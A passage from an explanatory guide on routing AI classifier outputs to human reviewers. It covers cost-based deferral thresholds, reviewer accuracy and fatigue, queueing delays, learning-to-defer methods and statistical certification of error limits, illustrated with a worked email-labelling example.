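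Sources helped reviewers in the default-judgment study. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and highlights the passages in the court file that support each recommendation. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Assisted students were right on about 94% of requirements and unassisted students on about 88%, a relative gain of 6.0%, and assisted students took 25.9% less time. The gains were largest on requirements for which students had to search many pages. Errors about the balance of the debt, for example, fell by 62%.

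The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements, so most of the gain came from its recommendations. The students caught most of its mistakes, which would have raised accuracy above 96% if they had also accepted all its correct recommendations. They reached only 94%, so they must have overruled some correct ones. These were ordinary cases, and both the students and the assistant might do worse on cases that a confidence signal had picked out as doubtful.

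The highlighted passages probably helped because a student could check the assistant's answer directly against the file, for example by reading the date of the last payment there. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to judge whether a textbook or guideline applied to the patient, and a real passage can seem to support a wrong conclusion. In the email system, highlighting the sentence behind a label is therefore likely to help reviewers more with checking what the customer asked for than with deciding which policy applies.

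### Errors that reviewers seldom see

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, even though they knew the percentage in advance. Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most people answer. A second opinion may therefore add little if both reviewers expect the model to be right.

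For the email system, this is a bigger problem among accepted messages than among escalated ones. At a threshold of 0.85, about 4.3% of accepted labels are wrong. If the person checking the audit sample misses half the errors, the company will estimate this rate at about 2.1%. Raising the threshold also makes errors rarer in the reviewer's queue, because the model labelled most of the added messages correctly.

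The Los Angeles court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, but Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The rarity of such defects may partly explain why the court granted those six requests, as may the four minutes that attorneys have for each case. The unassisted students, who had up to ten minutes and a checklist, rejected 73% of cases with such defects.

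Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the tests the programmers could run, and they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A system that requests a second opinion only when the reviewer feels unsure would therefore have missed most of the defects they left unfixed.

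A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small, but an occasional reminder may not be enough. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the programmers had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Because they all received this feedback, the improvement may have come from either the feedback or practice.

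Planting cases with known answers is a more systematic way to keep reviewers alert, and a field experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests it works. On a platform where people label medical images, 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had classified those images correctly. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the real ones. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, particularly when the researchers used the known images to correct people's tendency to underestimate it.

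The planted cases can also measure how many errors reviewers catch, provided the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. A company that planted only typing mistakes might find a catch rate near Beck and colleagues' 82% even if its reviewers catch fewer than a third of misapplied rules. The size of the error also affects the catch rate. Dong and colleagues' raters caught 55% of planted ratings that were four points off on a five-point scale, but 29% of those that were two points off. The safest source of planted errors is the model's own past mistakes.

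### How long a review takes

Measured review times range from under a minute to a quarter of an hour, depending on what the reviewer has to read and how carefully. They include timings that Chohlas-Wood (2026) cites in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, from a US state that rechecks food-benefit cases before it pays out.

| Work | Minutes per case | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one figure in a table, after some practice | 0.8 | Beck and colleagues |
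| Default judgment, court attorneys | 4 | Worledge and colleagues |
| Default judgment, law students with the assistant | About 4.3 | Worledge and colleagues |
| Default judgment, law students without it | About 5.8 | Worledge and colleagues |
| Default judgment, careful annotation | 14.1 | Worledge and colleagues |
| Food benefits, income only | Under 5 | Chohlas-Wood |
| Food benefits, broader check | About 7.5 | Chohlas-Wood |

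The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 debt cases a year to its staff for this kind of review. At four minutes each, the reviews would take up to 2,000 hours a year, and at 14.1 minutes, up to 7,050. The difference would occupy about three full-time employees.

Spending more time doesn't always make a review better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but fixing a defect itself takes time. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table, whether or not they judged it correctly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) controlled the amount of checking directly, though its reviewer was an AI model. The model caught 32% of planted errors in financial drafts when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup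 added about four times as many catches as each later one did on average.

Telling reviewers where to look can save more time than asking them to work faster. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which an AI flags a specific problem in a benefit case, assuming that a flag takes five minutes to check, that 80% of flags identify real errors and that reviewers fix 80% of those errors. Each corrected error then takes about 7.8 minutes of review. Without a flag, searching one part of a case is assumed to take ten minutes and to find the errors there half of the time. Each correction then takes at least 20 minutes, and more when many of the searched cases contain no error.

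These are assumptions, and the success rate matters as much as the speed. If reviewers fixed only 40% of the real errors, each correction would take twice as much reviewer time, about 15.6 minutes. An email system can apply the same idea by showing the reviewer why it escalated a message, for example because two labels scored almost the same or an order number was missing.

### What one review costs

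The $4 cost of a review in the email example covers more than the time spent choosing a label. One way to calculate it, again with invented figures, is to start with a loaded wage of $30 an hour, or $0.50 a minute. A loaded wage is the reviewer's pay plus taxes, benefits, equipment and supervision.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message and the customer's history | 2 minutes | $1.00 |
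| Choosing and recording the label | 2.5 minutes | $1.25 |
| Second opinion | 1 message in 10, 5 minutes of a specialist at $1 a minute | $0.50 |
| Training | 60 hours a year for each of two reviewers | $0.10 |
| Idle standby | 75 of 300 paid hours a month | $0.75 |
| Customer waiting | 1 customer in 10 writes again, 8 minutes to answer | $0.40 |
| Total | | $4.00 |

A company that counted only the 2.5 minutes spent on the label would put the cost at $1.25, less than a third of the total. The time spent reading the context is easy to overlook because the model has already processed it, but the reviewer still has to read it from scratch unless the system presents the relevant passages.

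Training adds little time per review here because two people handle 36,000 reviews a year. In the default-judgment study, 80 minutes of training for 12 cases came to almost seven minutes per case, longer than the review took. Over 1,000 cases, the same training would add about five seconds per case. Sharing rare escalations among many employees therefore increases the training time per escalation and gives nobody much practice.

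Idle time depends on how steadily cases arrive. If the company halved its escalations to 1,500 a month but kept both reviewers, the cost of idle time would rise to $3.75 per review and the total cost to about $7. An extra review during a quiet hour adds only about $0.90, for the possible second opinion and the customer's wait, because the company is already paying the reviewer. But cutting idle time can leave reviewers overloaded, which makes customers wait longer.

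The 3,000 monthly reviews cost $12,000 at $4 each. The reviewer who is right 95% of the time, however hard the message is, removes 930 errors, at about $12.90 per error. The one who is right on only 80% of the hardest messages removes 705, at about $17.00 per error.

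## Choosing the threshold from costs and available staff

The company should set the threshold where one more review costs as much as the errors it prevents. It can't find that point from the average cost per error removed, even though that average, $12.90, is below the $40 an error costs. The point depends on the costs of a review and an error, the reviewer's accuracy, and how busy the reviewers are, because each extra case makes other customers wait longer.

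### The cost rule

For a single message, let p be the chance that the model's label is right and h the chance that the label is right after review. R is the cost of a review and E is the cost of an uncorrected error. If the system accepts the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it escalates the message, the company pays for the review and for any error that remains, which comes to R + (1 − h) × E. Escalating is cheaper when:

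(1 − p) × E > R + (1 − h) × E

Dividing by E and rearranging gives the rule:

**Escalate when p < h − (R ÷ E)**

If the reviewer is perfect, h is 1 and the rule becomes p < 1 − (R ÷ E). Mozannar and Sontag give this simpler version for the older reject-option methods. Their own framework also allows a charge for each query, which leads to the version with h.

In the email example, R ÷ E is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.10. The threshold is therefore 0.90 with a perfect reviewer and 0.85 with one who is right 95% of the time. The monthly totals confirm the second figure:

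| Messages reviewed | Reviews | Remaining errors | Total | Total if an error costs $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $55,200 | $55,200 | $552,000 |
| Below 0.70 (15%) | $6,000 | $28,200 | $34,200 | $288,000 |
| Below 0.85 (30%) | $12,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 | $192,000 |
| Below 0.95 (50%) | $20,000 | $14,000 | $34,000 | $160,000 |
| All | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 2,000 reviews, which cost $8,000 but prevent only $4,000 worth of errors. A perfect reviewer would prevent $8,000 worth, so the total cost would be $24,000 at either threshold. This is because the model is right on 90% of those messages, which is the break-even point with a perfect reviewer.

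If an error costs $400, the rule gives a threshold of 0.94, and reviewing half the messages becomes the cheapest option in the table. The threshold stays below 0.95 however expensive errors become, because above that level the model is more reliable than the reviewer. Reviewing everything would therefore cost $80,000 a month more than reviewing half.

A rough estimate of the cost of an error is enough, because reviewing 30% of messages is the cheapest of the table's five options for any error cost between about $24 and $80. The company can also use the rule to work out the error cost that an existing threshold implies. With this reviewer and a $4 review, a threshold of 0.94 makes sense only if an error costs about $400. An organisation that can't assign a monetary cost to errors can set a maximum error rate instead. Some systems give the model the costs and let it apply the rule.

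### Using the right values of p and h

The reviewer's success rate in the rule must be the rate on messages near the threshold. The less reliable reviewer from earlier is right on 87.5% of all escalated messages, but on 95% of those in the band between 0.70 and 0.85. If the company put 87.5% into the formula, it would get a threshold of 0.775 and might accept that whole band without review, since the model is right on 78% of it. The monthly total would then be $43,200 instead of $39,000.

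If reviewers' success rate varies a lot, a single threshold may not be enough. A reviewer who was right on only 55% of the messages below 0.70 would improve on the model's 50%, but by too little to justify a $4 review. The company would then do best to review the messages between 0.70 and 0.85 and accept the model's output on those below 0.70, or find someone better at handling them.

The rule also requires calibrated scores. If they are not calibrated, the company can recalibrate them, or skip the formula and compare total costs at several thresholds on labelled messages, as in the table above.

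### When some errors cost more than others

Some wrong labels do more harm than others, and a single error cost of $40 doesn't reflect this. Sending a legal notice to the newsletter folder could make the company miss a court deadline, while sending a newsletter to the refund team wastes a minute. The expected cost of accepting a label is the sum of each possible mistake's probability times its cost.

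Suppose a review costs $4 and always finds the correct label. The model is 97% sure that a message is a newsletter but sees a 1% chance that it is a legal notice, and missing a legal notice would cost $1,000. That 1% chance adds $10 to the expected cost of accepting the model's label, so the message should be reviewed. Another message is 85% likely to be a refund request and 15% likely to be a complaint. Mistaking a complaint for a refund request costs $10 to fix, so accepting the label costs $1.50 on average, and the system should accept it without review. If the company used the same confidence threshold for both labels, it would get at least one of these decisions wrong.

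A threshold with a low total cost can also produce unequal results for different groups of people. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that a model had to classify as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When the system compared the classifier's confidence with the expert's to decide who answered, the gap rose to 0.449. An organisation should therefore measure such gaps for the whole system, even if its reviewers are fair when tested alone.

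### Two thresholds for yes-or-no decisions

In a yes-or-no decision, the score is often the probability of "yes", so scores near 0 or 1 indicate high confidence and scores near the middle indicate low confidence. Muric and Minton therefore set two thresholds and send only the cases between them to people.

If both kinds of error cost the same and the reviewer is perfect, reviewing a case with probability p of being positive prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That chance is highest when p is 0.5, so a limited number of reviews should go to the cases with p closest to 0.5.

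When the two kinds of error have different costs, the range of probabilities that calls for review shifts. Muric and Minton mention this extension but don't work it out. With a perfect reviewer, a person should check a case if answering "yes" and answering "no" would both cost more, on average, than the review. Suppose the model must decide whether an email is a legal notice, and p is the probability that it is. Missing a notice costs $400, a false alarm costs $20 and a review costs $4. Answering "no" costs $400 × p on average, which exceeds $4 when p is above 0.01. Answering "yes" costs $20 × (1 − p) on average, which exceeds $4 when p is below 0.80. The reviewer should therefore check every email with p between 0.01 and 0.80.

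The best thresholds also depend on which measure a company maximises. Muric and Minton's first measure counts the true "yes" cases that either the system or a reviewer identifies, so changing the upper threshold doesn't affect it. A company that maximised this measure alone could answer "yes" to everything. Muric and Minton also use the F1 score, which penalises false alarms. Without review, the best cut-off for F1 is at or below 0.5, so the most useful cases to review may not be centred on 0.5.

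In simulations with 10,000 cases and scores clustered near 0 and 1, the best F1 score was about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of cases. Reviewing more cases brought smaller and smaller gains. Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's system for deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and estimated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed.

The second result is less reliable than it looks because Muric and Minton had no correct answers for these pairs. They assumed the scores were calibrated and used them to simulate the answers. An overconfident classifier would look better in such a test, because its scores lie closer to 0 and 1 and it would appear to need less review. A company can use the method to choose which thresholds to try, but it still needs labelled cases to find out how many errors remain.

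### What a queue adds to the cost of a review

An extra email review costs only about $0.90 in a quiet hour, compared with an average of $4. That lower cost would justify a threshold of about 0.93. In a busy hour, the cost of an extra review includes both its handling time and the delay to everyone waiting behind it.

The standard model of a simple queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary at random. If the reviewer can clear μ cases an hour and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours. A reviewer who averages four minutes per case can clear 15 an hour. At 12 arrivals an hour, a case takes 20 minutes on average to complete. At 14 arrivals it takes 60 minutes, three times as long for about 17% more cases. At 15 or more, the queue keeps growing.

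Most of the added delay falls on other cases. In this model, one more case adds μ ÷ (μ − λ)² hours to the total time cases spend in the system, which is 1.7 hours at 12 arrivals an hour and 15 hours at 14. If each hour of delay costs the company $1 on top of the $4 for the review, the threshold falls from 0.85 to about 0.81 at 12 arrivals an hour and to about 0.48 at 14. At 0.48, the company would accept nearly every message until the queue shortened.

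The long-run average is still a crude guide, since a queue can be empty at ten o'clock and full at eleven. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy when the system can take the current queue into account. The model assumes that the expert is always right and that each case adds a cost for every round it waits. The system should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ error cost). The marginal cost is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in future waiting costs, so the threshold falls as the queue grows.

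In the main experiments, a review costs a quarter as much as an error, which would put the threshold at 0.75 if nobody had to wait. But a question arrives in every round, and the expert finishes a review in only 35% of rounds. With waiting costs included, the threshold never rises above about 0.69, even when the queue is empty. When the expert can always finish before the next question arrives, taking the queue into account makes no difference.

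A review can also come too late to be useful. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social platforms, where a harmful post does most of its damage while people are still viewing it. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms often set two fixed thresholds and send posts that fall between them to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng point out that this causes long delays when many borderline posts arrive at once and leaves reviewers underused when few do.

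Their method compares the harm a review is expected to prevent with the delay it would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. The average score alone doesn't determine the expected harm, because some kinds of post are harmless on average but include a few very harmful ones. Reviewing these kinds can prevent more damage than reviewing posts that are all borderline. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on the method's excess loss grows tenfold, while the loss from relying entirely on the model or entirely on people can grow a hundredfold.

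### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Sometimes a company can't hire more reviewers in time, so it has to divide up a fixed number of reviews. In the email example, two reviewers together have 300 paid hours a month and spend 4.5 minutes on each message, so they can handle at most 4,000 messages. That is enough for the 3,000 escalated at a threshold of 0.85, but not for the 5,000 that the company should review if an error costs $400. At that error cost, a third reviewer would add $4,500 a month in wages but save at least $20,000 by preventing 50 or more errors.

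*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) derives the best way to divide cases when each person or model must handle a set share. The system estimates how likely each one is to be right on a case, subtracts a "shadow price" that reflects demand for their time, and picks whoever has the highest result. With one model and one reviewer, the reviewer gets the cases where their chance of being right exceeds the model's by the most.

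The cases where review removes the most errors may not be those with the lowest confidence. Suppose the email company can review only 1,500 messages, and its reviewer is right on 60% of messages with confidence below 0.70 and 95% of the rest. Reviewing the lowest confidence band removes 150 errors, while reviewing the next band removes 255.

In tests on images, text and tables, policies that learned who was better at which cases made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads. In one test, two image classifiers trained at different hospitals each handled half the cases from a third hospital. The error rate was about 23%. An optimistic benchmark, which had no workload limits and had learned from the test cases themselves, had an error rate of 16%. Wu and colleagues assume that the system receives the correct answer after every case. A human fallback doesn't receive it for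 accepted cases, so it would learn more slowly and might not detect when the model got worse.

Staff schedules also change from day to day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns batches of fraud alerts within each analyst's workload limit. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert, then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost, counting missed fraud and false alarms separately. With teams of nine simulated analysts, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. The simulated analysts' errors depended on the details of each alert, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate for everyone, but real analysts might be harder to predict.

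A workload limit can protect accuracy as well as staff time. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated reviewers who improve during a short warm-up and then get worse with every case they handle, instead of making the usual assumption that accuracy stays constant. Their system tracks each reviewer's workload and keeps the share of cases it escalates between upper and lower limits. It was more accurate on all four image datasets than methods that assume constant accuracy.

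That result depends on how fast the simulated reviewers tire. On one dataset, their accuracy could fall to 40–50%, while the model was right on 65% of images, so a method that ignored fatigue was bound to do badly. The researchers took the fatigue curves from the psychology literature rather than measuring them on reviewers doing this work. A smaller decline can still change the threshold. If the email reviewer's success rate falls from 95% to 85% late in a shift, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The company would then save money by accepting the messages between 0.70 and 0.85 until a fresh reviewer arrives.

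### Training the router on the reviewers' record

All these methods need an estimate of how likely a reviewer is to be right on a particular case. Learning to defer gets this estimate from training data that contain each case, its correct answer and the reviewer's answer. The system learns from these data which cases to hand over.

Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one output, "defer", to a classifier's list of labels. During training, each example raises the score of the correct label, and also the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right. The trained system escalates a case when "defer" scores higher than every label. Training requires a record of whether the expert was right, but not of which wrong answer the expert gave.

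Few organisations have a reviewer's answer for every training case. Mozannar and Sontag tested a workaround on photographs, with a simulated person whose answers followed the pattern of real people's labels. They had human answers for only 5,000 images, so they trained a second model to predict when the person would be wrong and used its predictions for the remaining images. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test images. A simpler method, which modelled the classifier's and the person's accuracy separately and compared the two, reached 95.1%.

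But the more accurate system deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the simpler one. Per 100 images, it avoided 1.2 more errors but needed about 28 more reviews. Those extra reviews are worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 4% of what an error costs. If a review cost 10% as much as an error, as at the email company, the simpler system would be cheaper. Mozannar and Sontag didn't include a review cost in this test, and including one might have changed how often each system deferred.

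An organisation that can't retrain its language model can still train a separate router. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) calls this the two-stage approach: the model stays fixed while the router learns to choose between it and the available experts. The penalty for each choice can combine the chance of an error with a fee. Collecting every expert's answer to every training case is expensive, so the paper's method asks at most one expert about each case. It picks the expert at random and is more likely to ask when the routers still under consideration disagree about that expert. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

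Training the classifier separately from the deferral rule also helps when staff are absent. Alves and colleagues point out that if nobody is available to take the cases a jointly trained classifier was meant to hand over, it will do badly on them. A company whose reviewers work office hours but whose customers write at night has good reason to prefer a model trained on every kind of message.

### Learning when to ask while in operation

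A new system may have no record to learn from. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that starts with almost no labelled questions and must choose whether to guess or ask an expert for each new one. It gets no feedback on whether its guesses are right.

The system represents the meaning of each question as an embedding, a list of numbers that it treats as a point in space. The researchers assume that questions arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the expert is always right. They also assume that the questions with a given label fill a convex region, so any point between two points with the same label has that label too. For example, if a single number described each email and the expert had labelled the emails at 30 and 50 "refund request", an email at 40 would also be a refund request.

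The cautious algorithm guesses only when a question lies inside the region spanned by earlier questions with the same label, and asks an expert otherwise. Under these assumptions, it never makes a mistake. The number of expert calls grows roughly with (log T)^d, where T is the number of questions so far and d is the number of dimensions. In one dimension with five labels, it makes at most about 92 expert calls, on average, in the first 10,000 questions.

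The guarantee is of little practical use for language models because their embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The algorithm would need an enormous number of labelled questions before the known regions covered much of the space. Until then, it would ask about nearly everything. The researchers therefore added a setting that lets the system guess outside the known regions if one region is much closer than the others. This version can make mistakes, and the researchers have not proved a limit on its total cost.

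They tested it on Quora questions, sorted into 1,103 groups that could each share one answer, and gave the system one example from each group. A correct guess earned 1 point, asking lost 1 point and a wrong guess lost 10. Under the cost rule, the system should ask when its chance of being right is below 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%. The adjustable version lost fewer points than the three other methods, and its lead over the closest one grew over time. However, the researchers picked the setting that worked best on the same data, which couldn't be done in advance for a new system.

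Saketos and colleagues avoid the assumption about regions by learning how accurate the model is at each confidence level. Their system receives the correct answer only for escalated cases, after the expert has reached them in the queue. A simple running average of accuracy can therefore fail. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system starts accepting the model's answers at that level, no longer receives correct answers to compare them with, and may never fix a mistaken estimate.

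Their algorithm instead uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 questions, if the model is right in all of the first 10 reviews at a given level, the algorithm treats its accuracy there as only about 25%. If it is right in all of the first 100, the algorithm uses 87%. The system therefore asks for reviews often at first and less later. The proven limit on its average extra cost per question, compared with a policy using the true accuracies, shrinks towards zero.

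The researchers tested the algorithm with small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence signal. On two sets of mathematics questions, agreement was a useful guide to whether an answer was right, and a policy that treated it as the chance of being right did about as well as the algorithm. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide, and even unanimous answers from the larger of the two main models were right only 79% of the time. On those questions, that policy had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best learning version.

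These experiments drew questions at random from a fixed set and assumed that the expert never made mistakes. At the email company, a wrong correction would leave a customer's message mislabeled and distort the estimated accuracy. If the mix of messages changed, old reviews would become misleading, and the system would detect the change only at confidence levels where it still requested expert reviews.

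## Testing the threshold before launch

The email company chose its threshold of 0.85 by comparing costs on labelled messages. It can't use the same messages to estimate how well 0.85 will work next month, because it picked the threshold that worked best on them. Before launch, it needs to test the threshold on held-out cases, which are labelled messages it didn't use to make the choice.

### Why a chosen threshold often disappoints

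In any sample of messages, some thresholds look better than they are because a few wrong labels happen to fall just below them. A company that tries 50 thresholds and keeps the lowest one that meets its error limit is likely to pick one of these. Wrong labels in new messages will fall elsewhere, so the error rate will probably be higher than it was in the sample.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured how often this happens. They used three commercial models to sort 1,000 voice-assistant requests by purpose, each in 51 languages. For each language, they found the threshold that just kept the error rate among accepted answers within 5% on a random half of the requests, then applied it to the other half. Over 200 random splits, the error rate on the second half averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, close to the target, but it exceeded 5% about half the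 time.

Some of those misses are due to chance in the second half, since even a true error rate of exactly 5% would come out above 5% in about half of all samples. But a company that has promised at most 5% errors needs better than even odds of meeting that limit. Collecting more data doesn't solve this if the company still sets the threshold right at the limit. With 500 labelled requests per language, the share of misses was still about 50%, compared with 54% to 62% with 83 requests.

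Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, found the same with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to allow or block a message. Their system blocked doubtful cases without human review, and the error rate was the share of allowed messages that were harmful. With thresholds that met the limit on one set of data, the error rate exceeded it on the test data in 108 of 209 settings (51.7%), and in 19 of 23 when the limit was 5%. Most of these misses were small. Treating the scores as true probabilities led to fewer misses (42%) but much larger ones, up to 73 percentage points over the limit.

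### Choose, freeze, then test

The company first splits the labelled messages at random into two sets, before looking at any results. It uses the first set for every choice, including the prompt, the confidence signal and the threshold. It then freezes those choices and runs the system once on the second set. The threshold passes only if the upper confidence bound on the accepted error rate, rather than the observed rate, is within the limit.

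The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the company would see this few errors or fewer only 5% of the time. Statistical software calculates it from the number of accepted cases checked and the number of errors found.

| Accepted cases checked | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 43 | 4.3% | 5.5% |
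| 2,700 | 116 | 4.3% | 5.0% |

With a limit of 5%, 8 errors in 200 cases would fail the test even though the observed rate is 4%. The sample of 1,000 has a slightly higher observed rate but a lower upper bound, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. It would pass a limit of 6% but not 5%.

At a threshold of 0.85, the email system's true accepted error rate is 4.3%. The company would have to check about 2,700 accepted messages to have an even chance of passing a test against a 5% limit, and nearly 6,000 to have an 80% chance. At a threshold of 0.95, where the accepted error rate is 2.0%, a sample of 200 could be enough. But the higher threshold adds 2,000 reviews every month, while the company runs the larger test only once.

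The first row shows the smallest sample that can pass a 5% limit. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299 accepted cases with no errors.

The company can also test the whole system by sending the escalated test messages to its reviewers in the normal way. In a test of 1,000 messages, a measured system error rate of 4.5% would have an upper bound of 5.7%. This test takes more staff time, but it lets the company measure how often the reviewers succeed instead of assuming it.

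If the threshold fails, the company needs new labelled messages to test even a slightly higher one, because the results on the old messages influenced the new choice.

### Certifying one threshold among many

Some methods choose and test a threshold on the same data, correcting for the number of thresholds tried. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applies one such method to the confidence that models state in words. For each threshold, the method counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then uses these counts to calculate the upper bound on the error rate. It picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, every case goes to a person.

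If each of 20 thresholds had a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one did could be far above 5%. Shen therefore divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20, each must pass at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, and the upper bound for 8 errors in 200 rises from 7.1% to 9.6%. The company can then be 95% confident that the true accepted error rate is within the limit at whichever threshold the method picks, assuming that future cases are independent draws from the same population as the labelled ones.

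Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions built around common misconceptions. With 200 labelled questions per task and an error limit of 20%, the method certified a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task. The largest model could answer 99.8% of the science questions by itself but only 43.6% of the misconception questions. With a limit of 10%, the method certified no thresholds. Many of the models were too weak, but the sample was also small. A model that got 16 of 200 questions wrong (8%) would have an upper bound of about 12% on its error rate, even without the correction for multiple thresholds.

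The certificates also didn't carry over to other tasks. Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the misconception questions with five models. All five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The email company would therefore need a separate test before using its threshold for chat messages.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a 2026 paper, uses a less conservative correction. It tests thresholds from the strictest down and stops at the first failure. The method can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. It therefore doesn't need to divide the 5% among the thresholds, provided the order is fixed before anyone looks at the labels.

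Testing thresholds in order can require far fewer cases than dividing the error allowance among them. Yao and colleagues tried 50 thresholds with a 5% error limit at 90% confidence. Even with no errors, a threshold had to accept at least 122 cases to pass when they divided the allowance, but only 45 when they tested in order. If testing in order starts with a very strict threshold, however, the first test can fail because that threshold accepts too few cases. In Yao and colleagues' smaller sample, the strictest threshold accepted at most 26 requests in any language, so the procedure stopped at the first test. A company should therefore start with a threshold that accepts enough cases to have a chance of passing.

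With larger samples, the same procedure often found a threshold for two of the three models:

| Labelled requests per language | OpenAI's gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

*Share of language and sample combinations with a certified threshold*

Messoudi and Mansar also tested thresholds in order, at 90% confidence. The certified thresholds exceeded the limit on test data in only 12 of 153 settings (7.8%), and by a small margin. But in another 129 settings, the method certified no threshold. With a 5% limit, it found a threshold for 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset, and all 10 stayed within the limit.

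### The conformal approach

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any model, however badly calibrated. The simplest version limits the number of wrong answers accepted. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example with 300 labelled cases and a target error rate of 6.5%. Multiplying 301 by 0.065 and rounding down gives 19. The method picks the most permissive threshold that accepts at most 18 wrong answers, one fewer than 19 in case the next answer is wrong too. The expected error rate on a new case is then at most 19 ÷ 301, or about 6.3%.

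*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) uses a version that compares all the possible labels. Suppose the email company has 200 labelled messages and a target of 10%. For each message, the company subtracts the model's probability for the correct label from one. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 181st, because 201 × 0.9 is 180.9, which rounds up to 181. If that value is 0.70, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives a new message a 62% probability of being a refund request and 33% of being a complaint, the system keeps both labels and sends the message to a reviewer. If the model gives 75% to refund request and at most 15% to any other label, the system keeps only refund request and accepts it.

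The guarantee in both versions applies to wrong accepted answers as a share of all cases (c × r), not as a share of accepted cases (r). For the email system, the first figure is 3% and the second is 4.3%. The gap grows as coverage falls. A system that accepts only a quarter of its cases can meet a 10% target even if 40% of its accepted answers are wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible samples of labelled cases, and a company has just one sample. Vangala and Vangala found that the share of cases in which the kept labels included the correct one typically varied around the 90% target by about two percentage points with 200 labelled cases per language, and by about six with 20.

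| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of one frozen threshold | Errors among accepted cases | 95% confidence for that threshold | Test cases are independent and typical of future cases |
| Certified threshold | Errors among accepted cases | 95% confidence for whichever threshold it picks | The same, plus candidates fixed before anyone sees the labels |
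| Basic conformal threshold | Accepted errors as a share of all cases | On average over possible samples | Labelled and future cases are exchangeable |

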